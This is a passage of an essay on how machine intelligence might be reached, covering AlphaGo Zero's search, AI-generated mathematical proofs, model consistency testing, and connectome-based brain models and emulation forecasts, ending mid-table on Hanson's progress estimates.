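Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against treating the theorem as a limit on engineering. Van Rooij and colleagues could fairly answer that nobody has proved human behaviour to be one of the easy cases, but this defence is weak because their own standard is so low. A language model choosing at random among 50,000 possible next words would be right once in 50,000 times, and real models do far better on text that people wrote. This suggests that human behaviour is not like the distributions in the proof, though it doesn't make the models humanlike.

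The existence of people does not refute the theorem, because evolution only had to succeed once, in one world, rather than find a method that works for every distribution. The same is true of engineers, who also do not have to imitate people if they want a system that can design a vaccine.

In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem in logic, takes exponential time to solve. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem still holds because it needs only the weaker assumption that NP-hard problems take more than polynomial time. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem in NP has a polynomial-time solution, remains open. The refutation does weaken any reading of the theorem on which learning must take exponential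 time. A method that needed 2^√n steps would still be intractable by their definition, but for *n* = 10,000 it would take about 10³⁰ steps, compared with more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ for a method that needed 2ⁿ.

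## How search over learned representations works and what it has achieved

An automated search can't try everything. Chess has about 10⁴⁷ possible positions and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, about 10⁷¹, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). In 2017 the chess program Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second. At that speed it would need

10⁴⁷ ÷ (7 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.4 × 10³⁹ seconds

to visit every chess position, or about 3 × 10²¹ times the age of the universe. A computer a billion times faster would hardly improve matters.

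To succeed in a space this large, a search has to skip almost all of it. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 361 points, so there are about 2 × 10¹⁵ ways to play the first six moves. A player who can pick the five most promising moves at each turn has only 5⁶ = 15,625 sequences to consider. If they can also judge who is ahead after those six moves, they don't have to follow each sequence to the end of the game.

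Chess programmers wrote rules for judging positions, for example that a bishop is worth about three pawns. Go programs with hand-written rules reached strong amateur level, but nobody found rules good enough to beat the best professionals. The programs that eventually beat them had to learn how to evaluate positions.

### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. It used two neural networks, a policy network that proposed moves and a value network that estimated who would win. The policy network first learned to predict human experts' moves.

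Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published in 2017, describe a single network that does both jobs:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here *s* is the board position, *p* is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and *v* is an estimate of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

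Before each move, the program simulates 1,600 lines of play. At each position along a line, it chooses the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N).

N is the number of times the search has already tried the move from that position, and the total visits are the sum of N over all moves. Q is the average value of the positions the move led to, P is the probability that the network gave it, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and the search has tried four moves 100 times in all:

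| Move | P | N | Q | Exploration term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 79 | 0.50 | 0.5 × 10 ÷ 80 = 0.06 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.3 | 19 | 0.45 | 0.3 × 10 ÷ 20 = 0.15 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | −0.20 | 0.1 × 10 ÷ 3 = 0.33 | 0.13 |
| D | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 × 10 ÷ 1 = 0.01 | 0.01 |

The search tries B next, although A has the better average, because it has explored B much less. If this line leads to a position that the network values at −0.35, B's average drops to 0.41 and its total to 0.55, so the search goes back to A. It has spent no time at all on D, which the network considered almost hopeless. After the last simulation, the program plays the move with the most visits. (In training, it chooses the first 30 moves of each game more randomly, to see a variety of positions.)

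The training loop works as follows:

1. The network starts with random weights, so it plays at random.
2. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, using the search to choose every move.
3. For each position, the program records what share of the visits each move received and who eventually won.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the network so that its move probabilities get closer to those shares and its value estimate gets closer to the result.
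5. The new network plays 400 games against the best one and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them.

In step 4, the error to reduce is

(z − v)² − Σ π_a · log p_a,

plus a small penalty for large weights. The result *z* is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and π_a is the share of visits that move *a* received. The loop works because the search usually finds better moves than the network would choose by itself. A network that has learned to imitate the search then guides an even better search.

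After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days, reached a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. The same network was rated 3,055 when it played without search, choosing the move with the highest probability. By the usual Elo formula, a player 2,130 points behind would win about one game in 200,000.

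Even without any lookahead, the network's rating was close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015 using search and 176 graphics processors. Training had therefore stored a great deal of Go knowledge in the weights, and the program used that knowledge much more effectively when it searched.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. It predicted them more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's self-taught network did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, then began to choose previously unknown variations over them. It took much longer to learn "ladders", a way of capturing stones that human beginners learn early.

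AlphaZero, also from 2017, applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi and Go. *Learning to Play* reports that it became stronger than the leading programs in all three. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 875 times as many. AlphaZero made up for the difference by selecting more promising positions to examine.

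### From board games to language

The same approach can search for proofs, programs and answers to questions, but the space of possibilities is even larger. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of just 20 tokens. If only one of them answered a question, a blind search would never find it. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 50% would write the answer about once in a million attempts, and at 90%, about once in eight.

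A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of human writing, much as AlphaGo's policy network first learned to predict expert moves. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good results and penalises bad ones, can then improve the model on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. Each correct attempt is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. A common form of reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these differences. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from them. The model therefore needs to be fairly good before this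 stage begins.

Models can also search while answering. In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. OpenAI's Sheryl Hsu told Scientific American that the team had increased the model's thinking time from minutes to hours, with surprising gains. Google's system explored several solutions at once and combined them, according to a company statement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*.

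Repeated attempts are especially useful when a computer can check whether each one succeeded. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of solving a problem, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one of 500 attempts will succeed, but someone still has to find it among hundreds of failures.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses this principle to search for programs. A person supplies a starting program and a way to score it. Language models propose changes, a computer runs and scores each new version, and the system uses the better ones as starting points for more changes. The process resembles evolution, but the mutations come from models trained on a great deal of code, which makes far fewer of them useless. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and applying Volker Strassen's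 1969 method twice takes 49.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026 OpenAI used a much larger search to solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, allow a fluid that starts out smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 AI agents proved that they do when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running code and looking things up as it goes.) The proof describes a vortex that spirals inward, becoming longer, thinner and faster while its total energy stays finite.

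OpenAI's staff did not know how to prove this, but they steered the search in several ways:

- They asked some groups of agents to prove that such a breakdown is possible and others to prove that it isn't.
- They gave nearly 100 agents a simpler problem, about fluids without viscosity, which the agents solved in about 50 hours.
- They then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution.
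- They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with other groups.

The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. By then they had written around 130 billion tokens, roughly as much text as a million books. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports an estimate by OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck that the computing cost several million dollars. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports the company's estimate that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort.

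The search also started from human ideas. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to build a breakdown from an infinite series of smooth layers, but their method left the outside force too irregular for the prize problem. Quanta Magazine says that OpenAI's work relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's, and credits the AI with overcoming this limitation.

OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that turned out to be about the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were using the same approach with help from AI. Buckmaster had put drafts into Codex and asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on them. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before its release, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

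### Hundreds of proofs at once

A month later OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 and to have solved special cases of another 27%. When the paper was written, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer considered at least three of the problems important enough for a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

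Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of these results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, all 4,000 attempts cost $0.4 million to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, put the cost of the tokens needed for ten earlier results at about $2,000.

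The model made no reported progress on about 91% of the problems. This hardly matters in mathematics, because a failed proof does no harm if someone can tell that it failed.

Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, is often used to check them. A small program checks whether each step follows from axioms, definitions and earlier steps by fixed rules. Lean is a symbolic system of the kind Newell and Simon would have recognised, although people and language models now supply most of the ideas. After the agents found the Navier–Stokes proof, GPT‑6 Astra, an OpenAI model, took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it. About 42% of the 372 results in October came with a complete Lean proof.

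Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the theorem someone intended to prove. For example, a mathematician trying to prove that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, might leave out "that differ by 2". The remaining statement is easy to prove, and Lean would correctly accept the proof. People therefore still have to compare the formal statement with the original problem, but that is usually much less work than checking a long proof.

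### The Bitter Lesson

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in 2019 that the history of AI favours this kind of method. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, makes four observations:

1. Researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into AI systems.
2. This always helps in the short term.
3. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even hold it back.
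4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that uses more computing power for search and learning.

Sutton argues that because computing keeps getting cheaper, methods that can use more of it will overtake those that depend on human insight. He gives examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He also thinks the contents of minds are too complex for anyone to write down, so he wants designers to supply general methods of discovery and let the system work out the contents for itself.

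Go provides a nearly direct test of how human knowledge affects performance. AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and received hand-designed descriptions of the board. It beat top professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Zero, without that help, beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. AlphaZero then dropped another piece of built-in knowledge, that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections, and still slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero.

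Chess is a less clear example because Deep Blue, whose 1997 victory Sutton presents as a triumph of search, also relied on hand-built rules for scoring positions. AlphaZero replaced such rules with learning 20 years later.

People still design much of a learning system, which is a common objection to the Bitter Lesson. AlphaGo Zero's designers gave it the rules of Go, a way to score finished games and a network suited to a grid. When Silver and colleagues compared network designs, switching to a more modern type of network added over 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks added about 600 more. These large gains came from human ingenuity, but both changes improved how the system learned without adding knowledge of how to play Go.

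This refutes the idea that computing power alone produces intelligence, but Sutton does not claim that. He accepts that modern vision systems build in convolution, which applies the same pattern detector across a whole image. He argues against building in the contents of thought, which is what Cyc's staff did. The boundary is not always clear, since convolution also reflects a fact about the world, that a cat looks much the same on the left of a picture as on the right.

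Designers also have to supply a reward, which is harder outside games. The OpenAI team told Scientific American that the tasks expected of a general intelligence will be more loosely specified and harder to judge than mathematics problems. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025), the economist Brad DeLong asks how wide a range of problems suits search and learning, and what to do about the rest. No one can settle this from games and proofs, where a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded.

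Another objection is that language models succeed partly by copying people. They learn from human writing, and Google gave its Olympiad system a selection of good solutions. OpenAI's agents could consult a stored copy of the internet and built on a strategy that two mathematicians had already developed. AlphaGo Zero is a much purer example of success through search.

Sutton himself raised a version of this objection in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that language models learn to imitate what people say, not to work out what to do. In his view, they have no real goal, and predicting text gives them no way to find out whether an action was right. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would make them another example of the approach he warned against in "The Bitter Lesson".

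Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks answers part of this criticism. A model whose reward depends on a correct proof has a goal and a standard of success independent of what people would say, and nobody had written the Navier–Stokes proof for a model to copy. Sutton's point about learning from experience is harder to answer. During the Navier–Stokes effort, OpenAI improved its agents by replacing their model with a version that had received more training, so the agents' experience on the problem did not by itself change the model's weights.

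Using human writing is a good shortcut to machine intelligence, since the writing already exists. But the low cost of these systems doesn't include the work of the people who wrote it, and the systems' success is weak evidence of what search could achieve without human mathematics to learn from.

### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The same month, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy. One question shows several mugs of coffee, and the model has to count those in the foreground with no steam rising from them.

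The exam has 544 questions in 136 sets of four. The questions in a set are small variations on the same task, and each model tried every question six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a set right four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92%.

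Part of this drop is simple arithmetic. If GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8% accuracy came from random slips, it would get 16 out of 16 on only

0.978¹⁶ ≈ 70%

of the sets. It did much better because it mostly failed the same questions each time. Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail for lack of ability, since they solved at least one question in practically every set. For GPT-6.2 Astra that seems too generous. It had at least one success in four tries on 97.9% of the questions and four successes on 97.5%, so most of its remaining errors were on questions it could not do. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from consistent failures and half from erratic ones.

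About 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging which way an arrow points. More reasoning did little to fix these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its consistency score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of an altered puzzle.

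People had the opposite profile, doing best on the visual questions in the initial pool and worst on logic, language and mathematics. This fits Moravec's observation that perception is harder for machines than reasoning, although current models are far better at perception than the machines he had in mind.

The exam does not show how often models fail at everyday tasks, because it includes only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. It also excludes questions that fewer than three out of four people could answer. People still scored only 91% on the questions they were given from the final exam, and nobody tested whether they would be right 16 times in a row.

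Language models are general in the sense that they can attempt almost any task, but the results show that high ability in one area is a poor guide to their ability in another. We can safely assume that a person who can prove new theorems can also count mugs, but we can't assume this of a language model.

A system that is right 98% of the time at each step will complete a 100-step task without error only about 13% of the time. These errors matter less when they are easy to catch. In mathematics, the system can check its work in the proof assistant Lean and try again. A robot clearing a table may have no such check, and it can't undo a mistake like dropping a mug.

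### Success without understanding

The builders did not need to understand the methods that these searches found. DeepMind's researchers could not have written down the corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero came to choose, because no one had played them. OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof while its model was still in training and wrote that it was "focusing on understanding this model". The argument about self-understanding therefore does not rule out this route, at least for the abilities that search has already produced.

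Lean can establish that a theorem is true without helping anyone understand why. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read", though the pair later had a proof that Lean verified. In *The Mathocalypse*, a blog post about the October results, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to find many uses for the new ideas if and when they understand them.

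Builders who don't understand a system also have to test it to find its weaknesses. Nobody could have predicted from a model's weights that it would miscount the mugs. Kelly and colleagues began their exam by collecting model mistakes that users had posted on social media.

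## How emulation and machine learning depend on each other

Brain emulation projects already use machine learning at most stages. The software that follows neurons through a scan is a neural network trained on neurons people had traced by hand. Shiu's fly model used neurotransmitter predictions from another trained network.

These uses save labour. Training can also supply numbers missing from a scan, and a model completed this way is partly a copy and partly the product of a search.

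### Training a fly's visual system

A connectome leaves out how strong each synapse is and how fast each neuron responds. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) looked for these values in the part of the fly's brain that detects motion by giving a model the same wiring and training it to detect motion.

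The optic lobe, which lies behind the fly's eye, consists of hundreds of nearly identical columns. The team began by combining two partial reconstructions of the lobe into one local wiring pattern with 64 cell types, then repeated the pattern across 721 columns. The resulting network had 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections.

The model neurons leak charge as Shiu's do, but they pass on a graded signal instead of firing spikes. The strength of a connection is

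w = sign × number of synapses × strength per synapse.

The map gives the number of synapses, and gene expression data show whether each connection excites or inhibits. The strength per synapse is unknown, but the team assumed it is the same for all connections between the same two cell types. That left 734 unknown numbers, compared with more than a million without the map. They are a response speed and resting voltage for each cell type, and a strength for each kind of connection.

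The team then fed clips from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film, into the model. A second, smaller network used the activity of the model neurons to estimate how each part of the picture was moving. It received the activity from only one instant at a time, so it could not detect motion unless the model neurons had already computed it. Gradient descent adjusted the 734 numbers to reduce the error in these estimates. The team trained 50 models this way, and they ended up with different values.

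The team trained the models without recordings from real flies, so it could test them against recordings from 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond when light gets brighter and others when it gets darker. Biologists had established the preference of 32 types, and the models' median prediction was right for all of them. The models also correctly identified T4 and T5 cells as the detectors of moving bright and dark edges, and predicted that the cells feeding them are not selective for direction. However, they got the response of one input cell, Tm4, wrong.

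Both the wiring and the training mattered. Models with the real wiring but random values for the unknowns predicted the brightness preferences well but the direction preferences badly. Trained models that used only the average wiring between cell types, without the connections of individual neurons, predicted activity poorly.

Training on a task therefore recovers much of what a scan leaves out, but the modellers have to know what the circuit is for. Decades of experiments had established this for the fly's motion detectors. Nobody can specify a comparable task for most of the human cortex, so builders who fill gaps this way need some of the understanding that copying was supposed to make unnecessary. Lappalainen and colleagues also left out neuromodulation and electrical synapses, and motion detection is only one of the circuit's functions.

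### Why wiring leaves the activity open

The 50 models differed in their predictions for some neurons. In real flies, a subtype called T4c detects upward motion. T4c also detected upward motion in one group of models, but it detected downward motion in a second group and had no preferred direction in a third. The average errors of the three groups on the film clips were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively, so the second group's error was only about 0.4% higher than that of the group that matched real flies.

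Trained networks commonly reach equal scores while working in different ways inside. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) analysed thousands of networks trained on memory and decision tasks and found that these differences can be dramatic.

A wiring diagram alone does not determine how a circuit behaves. Suppose two neurons excite each other, and each multiplies its input by a gain that the diagram does not record. If the gains are 1 and 0.5, a signal halves on every trip round the loop, and only 3% of it is left after five trips. If both gains are 1, the signal never fades and the loop works as a memory.

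In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied this problem with pairs of artificial networks. The "teacher" network stands in for a brain, and the "student" network has the same wiring but not the teacher's gains and other single-neuron values. They trained the student to reproduce the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also predicted the activity of the rest. Two of the teachers had wiring from real flies, one from the circuit that drives a larva's movements and one from the system that tracks an adult's heading.

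Their full paper, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, reports that a connectome is often not enough to determine the activity. But recordings from a few neurons let the student predict the activity of the unrecorded ones well above chance. In the two-neuron loop, a recording of A shows how fast the signal fades, and B's signal must fade at the same rate because A is its only input. Without the wiring diagram, the researchers could not infer the unrecorded activity at all.

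The number of recorded neurons needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, roughly the number of independent patterns needed to describe it, rather than on the size of the network. The fly's heading system has many neurons, but their activity mostly reflects a single angle, so we can infer a lot about the rest by recording a few.

This is encouraging for larger brains, since recording every neuron in a mouse is thousands of times beyond current methods. But a brain that can do many different things presumably has many independent patterns of activity, and nobody knows how many recordings a whole mouse would require. The teachers were also unusually easy to model, because they followed the same kind of equations as the students and their neurons exchanged signals only through the wiring. In the worm, neurons also send signals outside the wiring.

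Sparse wiring also makes a network's activity easier to reconstruct. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that read handwritten digits, then tried to reconstruct their activity from their wiring and task. The reconstructed neurons had a median correlation of 0.85 with the originals when a tenth of the possible connections existed, but only 0.38 when four-fifths did. Adding a rough measurement of each connection's strength raised the median above 0.9 at every density, which is a good reason for scanners to record the size of synapses as well as their number.

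Modellers have begun to apply the same approach to mammals. In *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026) built a model of about 67,000 neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex, using wiring data, measurements of single cells and synapses, and recordings of activity. Training took about 6.5 hours on one graphics processor and used only responses to brief displays of moving stripes, but the model generalised to natural scenes.

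### Models trained on recordings

Other teams train a network directly on recordings, without the wiring diagram. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) describe a network that predicts how neurons in a mouse's visual cortex will respond to a video. They call it a foundation model, a term for a network trained on so much data that people can adapt it to many uses.

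The network has four parts. One uses the mouse's eye position to infer what it can see, and another accounts for its running speed and pupil size. A large core extracts features from the video, and a readout converts those features into a prediction for each neuron. The team trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, covering around 66,000 neurons. They then froze the core and fitted only the other parts to new mice.

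Accuracy was measured as a correlation, adjusted for noise so that a perfect model would score 1. Models using the shared core needed less than 30 minutes of recordings from a new mouse to pass a median of 0.65 on natural videos, while models trained from scratch on each mouse needed more than an hour. The core also helped predict responses to moving dots and noise patterns, although it had been trained only on natural videos.

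*OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of more than 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice and found that accuracy rose steadily with more data, while the gains from a bigger network levelled off. Language models had long benefited from growing in size because text was plentiful, but models of the mouse brain are still short of data.

Similar projects now model the human brain. In March 2026, Meta released TRIBE v2, which predicts how a human brain responds to sights and sounds. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) calls it a "digital twin of human neural activity". In November, Stanford's plan for a digital twin of the human brain made the news. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), scientists will collect the training data over five years, and questions remain about whether the model is feasible or would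 be useful.

The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) sets out ten research campaigns, each of which will add a domain of mental function to a single model. In the first, volunteers watch and listen to everyday scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. A powerful MRI scanner shows where brain activity occurs, and magnetic sensors show how it changes over time.

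Neither instrument can pick out single neurons across a living human brain, so the model will have the same weakness as Fudan University's simulated brain. It could become very good at predicting averages that many different circuits would produce.

### Whether prediction is enough

The mouse model is a simulation by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition. Its outputs match those of real neurons, but its core is a general-purpose video network whose parts do not correspond to cells in the mouse. Lappalainen's model is closer to an emulation because each of its neurons represents a real one, although its trained values may differ from the fly's.

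Although the mouse model was trained only on neural activity, Wang and colleagues used it to tell anatomical types of neuron apart, and related studies used it to predict which neurons share synapses. This shows that a neuron's responses carry information about its anatomy, but the model may still produce those responses differently from a mouse.

The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in AI models of the brain. It describes a published exchange between the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault over whether a model that predicts brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether an explanation requires modelling the body too.

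The best argument that prediction can lead to understanding is practical. A laboratory can record from a mouse for only an hour or so at a time, but it can show a digital twin a million images overnight, find the one that most excites a chosen neuron, and test that image on the animal. But if researchers don't understand the twin's network either, they have a more convenient subject to study and still can't explain how the brain works.

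Interventions test a brain model more strictly than passive recordings do, because a model that captures the right causes should predict what happens when an experimenter switches some neurons off. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* compared standard trained networks with networks that obey biological constraints. The constrained networks better predicted the effects of disturbing neurons with light, so accuracy on undisturbed recordings is a poor guide to whether a model works like the brain.

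Machine intelligence does not require explanation, but current digital twins also lack more basic abilities. They predict activity in part of a brain while the subject watches a video, but they do not learn from the video or decide how to respond to it.

### What machine learning has taken from the brain

Ideas have also moved from neuroscience into machine learning. The unit of an artificial neural network derives from McCulloch and Pitts's model neuron. Convolution draws on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's discovery of cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to edges in one small part of the scene. Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network based on this finding in 1980. DeepMind's Atari-playing program learned partly by replaying stored experiences, much as the hippocampus, a region important for memory, seems to replay an animal's recent movements.

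Other central ideas in machine learning draw little from the brain. Gradient descent did not come from studying neurons, and the transformer, the design behind most language models, came from work on machine translation. The ideas that machine learning did borrow from the brain were general and easy to describe, and none of them required a connectome.

Demis Hassabis defended this kind of selective borrowing at the Singularity Summit in 2010, the year he co-founded DeepMind. He argued for a middle path between symbolic AI, which largely ignored the brain, and full emulation, which copied far more detail than an engineer needed. He wanted to extract the brain's algorithms and build them in whatever way suited computers.

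The proposal relies on neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a brain solves, the algorithm it uses and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues use the same distinction in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024). They expect that detailed simulation of the physical parts is many years away and would waste a lot of computation, but warn that work on algorithms alone may miss details that turn out to be crucial.

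Some projects borrow the brain's overall layout. Yamakawa (2021), in *The whole brain architecture approach*, argues that general intelligence has too many possible designs to search, and that the brain can narrow them down. In this approach, one group describes the brain's regions and pathways in a standard format and proposes what each part computes. Programmers who know little neuroscience then build a module for each part. In the basal ganglia, for example, one set of cells corresponds to a module that estimates the value of actions, and the dopamine signal to the error in a predicted reward.

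Yamakawa acknowledges that neuroscientists know the operating principles of only a few regions, so most of the diagram has to be hypothetical. His case also depended on search requiring too much computation. Language models have since become far more general without a module for the basal ganglia, so there is less reason to think engineers need the brain's layout. It might still save them computation or data.

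### Whether brain-like AI would come before an emulation

If an engineer can use part of what a brain does, then work on emulation may produce a different kind of AI before it produces an emulation. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes is a prominent defender of this view. The argument runs as follows:

1. The cortex learns by means of a fairly uniform algorithm that it applies to sight, language and everything else.
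2. An emulation that can learn has to reproduce that algorithm, so its builders must first discover how the relevant parts behave.
3. Anyone who knows the algorithm can run it on a computer without scanning a person's synapses or matching the details of a human brain.
4. Therefore, brain-like AI will probably arrive before a human emulation.

In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) attributes to the philosopher Nick Bostrom a related worry that technology that brings emulation closer will often also bring "neuromorphic" AI closer. Such AI borrows the brain's principles without copying any particular brain.

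The argument is stronger when a model's parameters are trained. Suppose a team has mapped a cortex but does not know how its synapses change, so it trains the model until it performs well. Finding parameter values that make a system useful is much easier than finding the values a particular brain has, as shown by the fly-vision models that reversed the T4c neuron's preferred direction. The team could end up with a capable system that is not a copy of anyone's brain, and other developers could enlarge it and train it further.

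But people can map a circuit, and even run it, without learning how it computes, as the copied 6502 chip showed. Byrnes himself partly accepts this. He expects a connectome to add little to what researchers can learn about the cortex's algorithm from smaller studies, because it is a snapshot of a brain and doesn't record how the brain learns. Eth likewise says that neuromorphic AI needs more conceptual understanding, while emulation needs more understanding of details.

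But researchers do interpret the maps. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used the wiring of the fly's optic lobe to predict that six types of cell help it recognise shapes, which experiments can test. Lappalainen's models suggested that T4 cells detect motion by combining fast excitation with delayed inhibition from a neighbouring point. Researchers therefore partly understand the fly's visual system well before they have a complete emulation of it. This understanding has not yet led to a better learning algorithm, and engineers already had ways to detect motion.

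The reply also works better for maps than for emulations, because emulations need rules for how synapses change. Even so, a rule for one synapse may not amount to a learning algorithm. A biologist might discover that a synapse strengthens when two cells fire together and dopamine arrives soon after. But whether a large network of such synapses learns anything useful could depend on how the brain arranges them and when it releases the dopamine. If learning depends on a great deal of this arrangement, the useful part of the brain will be nearly as hard to extract as the whole. The argument therefore depends mostly on Premise 1.

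Experiments could test Byrnes's order of events, in which understanding comes before copying. Researchers could build a network from a small, well-measured patch of mouse cortex, using the mouse's own rules for changing synapses, then enlarge it and give it tasks that no mouse has faced. If it learned faster than an ordinary network of the same size, and lost that advantage when they shuffled its wiring, Byrnes's order would look likely. If the patch learned nothing useful on its own, but a complete emulated fly learned as real flies do before anyone could state its algorithm, copying would have come first. The mouse model of Ito and colleagues cannot settle this, because gradient descent set its synapses.

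## Which route was expected to succeed first, and how the forecasts have fared

Robin Hanson expected emulation to come before other kinds of AI, mainly because he thought other kinds of AI were centuries away. His argument, which he set out at length in *The Age of Em*, goes as follows:

1. In 20 years, researchers in a typical subfield of AI cover about 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability.
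2. At that rate, a typical subfield will take two to four centuries to reach human level.
3. A broadly capable AI needs human-level ability in most subfields, so it will take at least that long.
4. Emulation should be possible within roughly a century.
5. Therefore, emulation will probably come first.

Hanson's argument depends much more on premise 1, and on the step from past to future progress in premise 2, than on the exact figure in premise 4. He did not rely on that figure, since he thought emulation would succeed first even if it took several centuries.

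### How Hanson measured progress

Hanson worked in AI from 1985 to 1993. In 2012 he went back to a conference on probability-based AI, where a program that described short videos impressed him most. Judges found that 26.7% of its sentences were true and 7.9% described an important event. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson (2012) guessed that his old field had come 5 to 10% of the way to human level in 20 years, and that its progress had not sped up. A few colleagues who had been in the field as long roughly agreed.

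Over the next five years he put the question to experts he met from other fields. He asked about each field as people had defined it 20 years earlier, so that nobody could count only the areas that had turned out well. Some of the answers were:

| Subfield | Expert | Distance covered in 20 years | Total time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
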